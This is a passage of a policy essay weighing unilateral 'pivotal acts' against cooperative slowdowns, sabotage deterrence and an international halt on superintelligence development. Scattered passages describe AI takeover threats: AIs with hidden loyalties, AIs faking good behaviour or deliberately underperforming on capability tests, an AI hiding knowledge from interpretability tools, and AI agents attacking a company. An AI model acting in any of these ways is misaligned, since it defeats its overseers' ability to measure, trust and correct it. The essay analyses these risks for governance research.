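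Precision is especially important at this scale. If the system watched ten billion devices and wrongly flagged only one in a billion each day, the human reviewers would still receive ten false alarms a day, each about a device that somebody might have to destroy.

One commenter thought the disagreement was about whether any process leads to a safe world at all. If a single actor destroys everyone's AI hardware, it is at least clear why nobody can build an AGI afterwards, and the commenter knew of no process with an equally concrete ending. An enforced international agreement would be an obvious candidate, but someone would have to specify it in similar detail.

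### Bensinger's defence of keeping the option

In the same discussion, Bensinger said he welcomed Critch's idea of a pivotal process but objected to discouraging people from talking about pivotal acts. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act shouldn't make the subject shameful, because that would give up on the cases in which everyone's survival depends on one.

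He also noted that a "safer" action can mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster, or one that is less likely to be followed by a disaster from any cause. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators restricted testing, which reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Likewise, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts becomes less likely to destroy the world itself, but does nothing to stop another laboratory from destroying it later.

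Bensinger expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones. Every additional partner or committee would therefore take time from the careful project, which needs it most, and a long plan with many participants would make mistakes harder to notice. But a process that takes years and can start before AGI exists avoids much of this disadvantage. Critch's proposal is therefore much stronger if work on it begins now than if a laboratory waits until the day it builds AGI.

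One critic in the discussion gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved. He suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously while stating its own low estimate of that option's chances. These estimates are impressions, but a chance of at least 2% gives both people good reason to keep studying both options.

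Another commenter argued that a laboratory's intentions hardly matter, because a laboratory with an aligned AGI will ask it what to do, and the AGI will talk the laboratory out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Rivals can foresee this, the commenter argued, so the laboratory's earlier plans should not affect the race. I don't think this works, because the harms Critch describes arise while the laboratory is still hiring, negotiating and racing, and rivals have no reason to assume that its AGI will be aligned or that its staff will take the AGI's advice.

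A critic in the exchange about the strawberry task and CEV charged that pivotal acts amount to taking over the world. Bensinger answered that this phrase brings to mind conquerors, and that a pivotal act would differ from every past conquest in several ways. He argued that everyone will die if nobody carries one out, and that it matters much less who does it, because the universe has more than enough resources for everyone. He added that the people who do it need not impose their own values, since they could commit themselves to something like CEV. He did not deny that any group in that position, whether a company, a government or an international body, would face serious risks and temptations.

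Bensinger's critic replied that whoever prevents everyone else from building AGI becomes a kind of world government, and will be greatly tempted to use its AI for other purposes. Bensinger shared the pessimism about any group that would give in to that temptation. They agreed about the power such a group would have but disagreed about whether the description was fair. Bensinger is right that the motive would be unlike Napoleon's, but people who live under a power usually care about what it can do to them as well as why somebody acquired it.

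People can also believe that humanity needs a pivotal act without wanting today's companies to attempt one. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's alignment plan but praised the company for publishing it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. When a reader asked about MIRI's own plan, Bensinger replied that he would recommend that frontier groups aim for the pivotal act that is easiest to align. Another commenter objected that a pivotal act takes exceptionally good judgement, and that people who push AI capabilities forward have already shown bad judgement by doing so, which would make the organisations closest to having the power the wrong ones to encourage.

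### What an adequate project would look like

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists what a project would need before anyone should trust it with an AGI. Yudkowsky wrote the list in November 2017 in response to an AI researcher's question, and MIRI published it in 2022. He describes several levels for each condition, from a token effort up to "adequate", and adds an "excellent" level for three of them (command, operational security and resources).

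| Condition | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | Contracts and voting rights, but not how leaders will behave under pressure |
| Closure | All staff accept secrecy, and only those who need a piece of information have it | What has leaked so far |
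| Operational security | Even a major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort | Staff screening, isolated servers, and the results of test break-ins |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders explicitly aim for something like CEV, and put not harming humanity first | Public promises and past conduct |
| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence | Written assumptions and reviews, if the reviewers are good enough |
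| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else | Chips, money, staff and published results |

The requirement for trustworthy command is unusually strict. An adequate board would not object to the technical leaders keeping a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the public. This protects the project from a reckless board by letting the technical leaders overrule the people legally in charge. An outsider who distrusted those leaders would see this as a defect.

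Yudkowsky wants so much secrecy because he expects the project to have an AGI for at least a year before it can align the system well enough for even the smallest pivotal act. During that time, anyone who had the code could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and destroy the world. He also guesses that somebody who stole the main ideas could build a dangerous version with 10% of the labour. A commenter added that physical and computer security can't stop researchers from resigning and taking what they have learned to a competitor.

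Security is probably the easiest of these to test from outside, since inspectors can hire people to attempt a break-in. A successful attempt would prove that the project is vulnerable, though a failure would show only that those particular people couldn't get in. The results would probably be poor, because *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) finds American frontier AI research vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. The weaknesses it examines include hardware supply chains, personnel, energy supplies, and electronic emissions from equipment.

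Outsiders can also fairly easily see a project's resources, because large data centres are hard to hide, but they can't easily see a lead that comes from secret algorithms. They can read a contract that puts the safety team in control of the code, but they can't tell whether anyone will honour it once the AGI works. Leaders' promises to serve everyone are even weaker evidence, because people who meant to keep the power for themselves would promise the same.

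The alignment mindset is the hardest to verify. Yudkowsky thinks people with only ordinary caution can't recognise someone who has more, and that naive observers can't tell useful paranoia from empty statements about safety. In 2017 he wrote that getting a project to this level would essentially require trusting him or Soares, though he held out some hope for a project under Christiano. A government can't use "trust one of these three people" as an inspection standard, and a rival government certainly won't accept it, even if he was right about who understood the problem.

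The conditions also conflict with inspection, because an inspector who sees enough to judge the project can leak what they see. So the more closed a project is, the less its rivals can know about it, and they will probably assume the worst.

A merger doesn't solve this, because a joint project tends to end up with the weaker partner's level of secrecy. In Yudkowsky's example, a project that screens its staff thoroughly joins one that relies on non-disclosure agreements, and the merged project then includes unscreened people. Pooling resources lengthens the lead and may end a race, but every new partner can lower the standard of secrecy.

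His best case is a single global project with ten or more extra years to work on alignment and nobody racing against it. He calls this "unrealistic" and advises people not to attempt it. He thinks they could not give such a project trustworthy leaders and would only create an even more dangerous competitor.

The six conditions also raise a problem for Bensinger's claim that it matters little who performs the act. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the first limited AGI to be able to defend the world against an unrestrained superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to prevent anyone from creating one, which would mean watching every other AGI project so closely that it would be simpler to run all superhuman science on their own system. They would then hold a veto over uploading people, enhancing intelligence and attempting CEV. If they used it badly, most of the future's value could be lost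 for good, so it would matter enormously who acted first. Yudkowsky also rejects a majority vote as a safeguard, because voters might decide that uploaded minds aren't people and deprive nearly everyone who will ever live of their rights.

### Rivals who would rather sabotage than lose

The rivals discussed so far are other laboratories, which can race the project but can't lawfully attack it. Governments have more options. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will respond to a rival's bid for dominance by sabotaging it. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

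The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* issue argues that a state that builds a superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control. If it keeps control, it can undermine their security, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The rivals therefore have reason to intervene without first settling how hard alignment is. They might start by stealing information, then covertly damage the project. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that the proposal extends to cyberattacks on data centres and even physical strikes on chips and power supplies. A credible threat of intervention deters the state from trying to build a superintelligence.

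A laboratory that plans a pivotal act is in a bad position even if it really would do one limited thing and stop. Other governments can't see its intentions, and an AI that can disable all their chips can probably disable their armies too. The laboratory would also need the protection of a state that could retaliate against an attack, and would have to give that state some say in how it used the AGI.

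Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists the main criticisms of the idea, which it attributes to people at MIRI, RAND and IAPS, a policy research institute. These critics doubt that states can observe what rivals are doing, that anyone knows where the red lines are, that sabotage would stay limited, and that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a training run for a superintelligence may look like any other large training run. Suppose that 5% of a rival's large projects are real bids for dominance, and that a spy agency detects 80% of them while wrongly accusing 10% of the rest. Only about 30% of its accusations would be right, so a government that acted on each one would mostly be attacking ordinary commercial projects.

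Even with perfect spying, a rival would not know when to strike. At some point between OpenAI's "research intern" and the full automated researcher it hopes to build, the rival might decide that the company had begun an unstoppable acceleration, but the work would probably change a little every month, so there would be no obvious day to act. A rival that strikes early may start a war over a commercial product, but by the time it is certain, the AI may already be able to defend itself.

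The nuclear comparison fails partly because of what the loser loses. Let W be what a state gains from a successful bid, L what it loses if sabotage stops the bid, and d the chance that sabotage succeeds. The state is deterred if dL > (1 − d)W, which means that

d > W/(W + L).

If the punishment were nuclear war, L might be 99 times W, and a 1% chance of war would be enough to deter the state. Sabotage may only destroy a data centre and delay the project by some months. If L is a quarter of W, the chance of stopping the bid has to be more than 80% to deter it. The state can also try again, and if each attempt has an 80% chance of being stopped, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds.

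A state is easier to deter when alignment is harder. If the state believes that an unsabotaged bid has a 30% chance of ending in loss of control, and considers that as bad as success is good, W falls from 1 to 0.4. With L still at 0.25, sabotage now has to succeed only about 62% of the time to deter the state. If the state thought the chance of losing control was 50%, it would expect to gain nothing from a bid and would hardly need to be threatened. The threat of sabotage therefore matters most for governments that trust their own engineers, which are also the hardest to persuade to cooperate.

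The most serious criticism is that sabotage could lead to escalation. The target may not know whether an intrusion is meant to disable one AI project or to prepare for a wider attack, and it may retaliate with force against something unrelated to AI. The threat of sabotage also encourages every project to hide, protect its computers and finish quickly. The isolated servers and guards that Yudkowsky describes would make a project harder to steal from, but also harder to watch and to sabotage. A rival that saw these defences being built might attack before they were finished.

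Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, and that the situation needs stabilising measures.

Deterrence by sabotage is both a forecast that states will attack each other's AI projects and a policy for protecting the world, and the criticisms count much more against the policy. Frightened governments may attack each other's data centres even if they can't see clearly what is happening there and haven't agreed on a threshold for attacking. Poor information could make attacks more likely, because each side would have to act on suspicion. A project that hopes to act alone therefore has to reckon with the forecast even if the policy is unworkable. The policy would require states to agree on what they will treat as a bid for dominance and to let one another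 verify that none is under way, which is close to the cooperation that a lone project hopes to do without.

### Keeping the power afterwards

A project could avoid sabotage and have an AGI that does exactly what its operators ask. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use such a system to seize a country. According to the paper's summary on the EA Forum, leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and they could succeed even in established democracies.

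Dictators have so far needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and they fall if enough of these people refuse. AI could remove this protection by doing their work. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could help someone seize power. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. Somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

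A project that performs a pivotal act must be able to overcome everyone else who might build an AGI, and must keep that ability to itself afterwards. It also needs an AI that obeys its operators even when most of the world would object. The same obedience would help an operator who wanted to rule. Solving alignment therefore makes the political problem worse. A would-be dictator can't rely on an AGI that nobody can align, but once the operators can align one, everyone else has to trust them not to use it to take power.

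The danger remains even if alignment is hard, because a plotter may be too confident to notice the difficulty. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted coup would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and could not easily ask other people to help control it. A hurried pivotal act that the operators hid from their own government would have much the same weakness.

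Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects adopt rules against misuse, audit for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They recommend that governments oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Several of these measures conflict with Yudkowsky's conditions. He wants as few people as possible to have the code, because any one of them could destroy the world with it. Davidson and colleagues want access shared among enough people that none of them can rule the world.

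The two aims are easier to reconcile if the project shares control without sharing the code. It could keep one copy in one secure place and require several bodies to approve each task. Suppose that the AGI accepts an order only if four out of five bodies agree, and that each body has an independent 10% chance of being willing to abuse the system. The chance that at least four would be willing is about 0.05%, compared with 10% for a single operator. If each body has a 90% chance of approving a task that is needed, there is about an 8% chance that they will block it. Bensinger fears this kind of delay by committee, but with these numbers the added safety seems worth it.

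The benefit depends on the bodies being independent. Five officials who answer to the same president provide little more protection than one. It also depends on the AGI checking for four approvals, so somebody has to audit it for a hidden instruction to obey one person. Rivals would want their own auditors to do this, and a few of the five votes, and if the project agreed, it would no longer be acting alone.

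## Cooperative plans and the alignment difficulty each can bear

A project that gives its rivals votes and auditors has begun to cooperate, and cooperation helps with alignment mainly by buying time. Proposals range from one laboratory slowing down on its own to an international halt. A plan is enough only if

time gained × rate of alignment progress ≥ work still missing.

The missing work is how many years late alignment would be if nobody slowed down and research continued at its usual pace. The rate is the speed of research during the delay, where 1 is the usual pace. If alignment would be six months late, a two-year delay is enough even if researchers work at a quarter of their usual speed. If it would be ten years late, they would have to work at five times their usual speed during the same delay.

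| Plan | Who must agree | What others must be able to verify | Time it could buy | How late alignment can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader spends its lead | Its managers and owners | Nothing | Weeks or months | A few months |
| Developers slow down together | Every developer near the front, and their governments | That nobody is secretly training or using a more advanced model | A year or two, if outsiders don't catch up | About a year |
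| Rivals join one project | The rivals, including on who leads | That the project is careful and no member has a private one | The gap to the best outsider | About a year, or more if all the leading states join |
| States halt development | The United States and China, then everyone else with enough chips | Where the chips are, how people use them, and what researchers are working on | As long as enforcement lasts | Possibly decades |

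The last two columns are rough judgments.

### A leader that spends its lead

In the simplest plan, which requires no one else's consent, the leading developer pauses work on making its AI more capable, works on safety, and resumes before anyone overtakes it.

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano said he expected concern about AI risks to delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but fairly subtle. In his median "doomy" case, he expected a delay of one to two years, and he thought institutions and politics would make a longer one difficult. These figures are for the whole field, so one company acting alone should expect less delay.

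The size of the difference depends on its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months. The figures come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on his latest essay.

That essay, published on 30 November 2026, announced such a delay. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to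 work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. Smaller experiments continue and will recover some of the lost time.

If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. That is enough time to repair software and move staff, but very little for a research problem that people don't yet know how to solve. Shareholders may also object to a longer delay. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November, and its shares were up about 8% on the day it announced the delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

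Alfour broadly accepted Christiano's estimates of delay but doubted that people would make good use of it. Christiano expected companies to put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Alfour worried more about whether funders can tell good alignment work from bad, because if they can't, even a large budget might achieve little. He thought people are bad at agreeing about abstract ideas such as "corrigibility" and at breaking them into smaller, testable parts.

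Christiano thought researchers could get much better feedback than that. They can reproduce some failures on a small scale, such as an AI cheating to earn its reward, and measure whether a remedy works. If AIs that fake good behaviour turn out to be a real problem, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that researchers could study them this way. If a plan requires people to understand a model's internal workings, researchers can try it on models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

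Alfour expected such methods to fail when AIs leave the laboratory. An AI that can keep notes on the internet, for example, may store some of its knowledge outside its own network, where tools for reading the network won't detect it. Christiano asked why this would first happen at about the time AIs become catastrophically dangerous. If it happened earlier, researchers would see their tools fail while they could still recover. Alfour replied that he expected catastrophe because of this change.

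The value of a delay depends on which of them is right. If Christiano is right about feedback, a year of work on existing models could yield close to a full year of progress. If Alfour is right, it might yield only a few weeks' worth, and a leader would have used up its lead on research that failed when it was first needed.

They also disagreed about whether warnings would persuade anyone to slow down. Christiano expected companies to respond if tests showed that an AI had a real chance of seizing power, or if small models behaved well until they were able to overpower their overseer. Alfour thought laboratory results would not persuade people, and that a real AI would wait until it expected to win. Events in 2026 partly support Christiano. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, though they were far from able to take over, and Amodei cites the attack as one of his two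 reasons for wanting a slowdown. But Anthropic has so far delayed by six weeks, which is well below even Christiano's lower estimate for the field.

### Developers that slow down together

A company can promise in advance to stop if its safeguards fall behind, but keeping the promise puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals haven't made the same one. Anthropic dropped such a pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, no American laboratory usually has a lead of more than a few months.

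Senior staff at several leading laboratories described the same pressure in July. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he was worried that AIs had begun to help build their successors. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment, in a passage that The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*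 quotes in full. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that developers in China and elsewhere don't speed up while American companies slow down.

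Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports. In assurance game terms, each company told the others that it would prefer to cooperate. None said how much it would slow down, or what it would do if another company didn't.

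Evaluators inside a company could see whether it was training a forbidden model, which outsiders mostly can't. Anthropic has offered such evaluators desks, badges and laptops. For a pact to hold, though, they would also have to tell the other members what they found, without revealing the company's methods. If they reported only to the company's own management, its rivals would have little reason to trust it.

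### Limits on speed and limits on power

Amodei (2026) proposed principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more advanced. His most specific proposal was that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

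The wait limits how often AI can improve itself. A 90-day wait would allow a company at most about four rounds a year, however fast its AIs worked, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's current internal rule of 14 days, which exempts safety work, would allow 26. The wait therefore has little effect on a company that takes a year to train each model, but a large effect on one whose AIs could build a successor in a week.

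A limit on the number of rounds doesn't limit how much each one achieves. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman addressed this in a memo that OpenAI published within hours of Amodei's essay. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), they suggested shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. The two proposals fit together well in principle, but these limits would be harder for inspectors to check than a 90-day period, because nobody has an agreed measure of how much smarter than people an AI is, especially one that might deliberately do badly on the test.

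Amodei calls current models a gold mine of insight into what can go wrong, so his plan suits alignment problems that already appear in them and that careful staff can fix. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the plan as a theory that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. He largely agrees that safeguards work for today's systems, but he considers Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If Soares is right that the worst problems appear only when an AI becomes much more general, an extra year with current models would teach researchers far less than Amodei hopes.

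The plan also can't gain more time than the American lead over China. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and slow to half speed, while the Chinese companies continue at the pace both had before. China draws level after 18 months. In that time the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained them nine months, the same as their original lead. Slowing more sharply would use up the lead sooner and gain the same nine months. On Amodei's figures, a purely American slowdown could therefore gain six to 12 months, which falls short of a year or two.

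He hopes to hold China back as well as negotiate with it. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and wants to stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres or training their models on the outputs of American models. If Chinese developers depend heavily on those outputs, they would slow down when the leading developers did, so the leaders could delay for longer than their lead. But the Chinese government may doubt that the proposed restraint is for everyone's benefit while it is being denied chips.

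Even within the United States, competition law may prevent the companies from agreeing to slow down. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the exchange of 12 September was an illegal agreement between competitors. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), a Spanish-language commentary, reports that two former American competition officials think companies need no exemption to collaborate on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees that joint testing is lawful, but thinks a pact to slow innovation is close to the core of what competition law forbids. The court had not ruled by 19 November.

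A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid that problem and also bind companies that never volunteered. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that large laboratories could afford the costs of Amodei's rules and small ones couldn't. Congress could reduce the burden by exempting smaller models, but the exemption would cover some that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Other critics consider the rules far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

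### Rivals that join one project

Companies that slow down together still have to watch one another, since each could speed up again. If they worked on a single project, a member would have much less to gain by cheating.

The best-known promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

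In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with five teams of random ability, the best team leads the second by 1/6 on average and the third by 1/3. If the runner-up drops out to help the leader, the lead therefore doubles, even before counting what the new staff contribute. When the teams consider losing as bad as a disaster, this reduces the average risk of disaster from 83% to 67%. That is a large improvement from one decision, but the risk remains very high because three other teams are still racing.

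The promise works best when one project is clearly ahead. If several are within a few months of each other, each may have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years and can expect to finish first. OpenAI would also judge whether a rival was value-aligned. A company that thought its own engineers were the most careful could keep competing without admitting that it had broken its promise. An outside body could decide instead, but the Charter doesn't provide for one.

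*Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a central part to the IAIA, an imagined international agency that monitors AI and helps to regulate it. The scenario also includes Magma, a cautious company that expects to build transformative AI soon. If Magma hurries, its AI may be misaligned, but if it waits until it is sure the AI is aligned, a less careful developer may build transformative AI first.

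Before it has an AI it trusts, Magma can improve its position by making deals with other companies, sharing safety methods widely while keeping dangerous knowledge secret, and telling the agency what its tests have found. Once its AI seems safe enough, Magma can use it defensively, for example to find weaknesses in software before a hostile AI does. The agency can look for dangerous projects elsewhere and press for stronger measures if it finds them.

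This helps most when Magma's problem is not knowing how much time it has. A company that can't see its rivals' progress has to assume they are close. If the agency can show that the nearest careless project is a year behind, Magma can safely spend most of that year on alignment. But if Magma needs ten years, it learns from the same information only that it will lose. The agency would then have to stop the other projects, which would turn the joint project into a halt.

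A merger of American companies gains no more calendar time than a joint slowdown, because the best outsider is still six to 12 months behind, but the members can use the whole gap without worrying about one another. If China joined too, the next outsider would probably be much further back. The members would then have to agree on where to put the computers and who could give orders to the AGI, and verify that no state had kept its best people for a second, secret project. Inspectors looking for such a project would need to know where the large collections of chips were, which is most of what they would need to enforce a halt.

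### States that halt development

In 2017, MIRI's strategy depended on a careful project building a limited AGI and using it to end the acute risk period. MIRI no longer expects this to be the solution. By the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, aiming to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

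By then, MIRI had lost much of its remaining hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. It still thought a halt was unlikely, but it thought every other plan it knew of was less likely to work. One colleague at MIRI disagreed and argued that it could contribute more through technical research, including research to support regulation.

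MIRI still wants a stable period, but it now looks to an agreement between states to provide one, rather than to a new technology. The old plan required somebody to align a powerful system within a few months or years, before the stable period began. The new plan, a halt, can bear the greatest alignment difficulty because nobody has to align anything until the danger is under control.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team compares a halt with three other directions the world could take. In its "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. "Light-Touch" continues the present arrangement of private companies competing with little interference. "Threat of Sabotage" resembles the deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. The team rates each for four risks, including "bad lock-in", in which something like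 a dictatorship becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgments of a team that openly favours a halt. They still show how far MIRI's views have moved. The US National Project is close to a pivotal act carried out by a government, and the team considers it one of the two worst scenarios for loss of control.

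Because governments don't yet agree that they should halt AI development, the team recommends that they first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop it if they later decide to. A government that doubts the case about misalignment could still want an off switch to keep AI away from terrorists. An off switch doesn't delay AI development by itself, but if a frightening incident suddenly made governments willing to act, having one ready could save years.

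### What a halt would have to verify

The team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes how this might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and monitor considerably smaller ones. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing AI systems.

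The limits on chips and on training support each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the threshold for banned training. With 1,600 chips, it would take 18 days. Inspectors therefore need only find groups of a few hundred chips, or notice when chips go missing between the factory and the data centre.

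Yudkowsky objects that joint restraint only postpones the deadline unless hardware and algorithms also stop improving, and his objection applies here. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After ten years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes almost 60,000 times as many today, so the ban would permit far more capable systems than any that now exist. If chips also doubled in speed every two years, 50 new ones could do the work of the 1,600.

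The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the prohibition slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, the gain over ten years would be about sixfold, and the coalition could compensate by lowering the ceiling a few times. But research is much harder to watch than chips. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, while somebody with a better algorithm may need only a laptop and a few tests. Inspectors would have to rely on methods such as interviews and on people willing to report their colleagues.

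MIRI's team thinks the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but admits that new methods of building AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist. The longer governments wait, the lower the ceiling has to be and the more chips they have to find.

A halt must also last until people can resume safely, which the team thinks could take decades of research. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 21% chance of lasting 30 years, compared with 74% for one with a 1% chance. This favours using the halt for work that would let it end safely sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

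Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. His point about authoritarian states is a good objection to a halt by democracies alone, but a much weaker one to an enforced halt that includes China. And if Anthropic changed its mind and stopped alone, that would gain the world a few months at most. A developer that might conclude that alignment is too hard therefore has its own reason to want an off switch in place beforehand.

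### Where governments stand

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of this. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are to monitor their models, give an internal team the power to check the controls, hire an independent evaluator, and have a board committee oversee it all. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It could help to verify a slowdown, but it sets no limit on how fast a company may proceed.

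Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents, after a summit in Washington in late September. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026).

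Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent says in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) that they agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Such a rule could prevent some terrible accidents, but it doesn't restrict training a more powerful model. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't specify them, so it is hard to give that agreement much weight.

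On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that people must be careful with AI but that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. An international halt would be a form of global regulation. Trump could change his mind, and his government has already moved from talking about dominance to setting up a hotline, but no agreement with compute ceilings and inspectors is close. The United States and China also still disagree over American restrictions on advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes, although their leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

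The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis has endorsed it. The principle is easy to accept, since even a company that is racing can sign it if it intends to stay in control. By the start of December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law to slow AI development.

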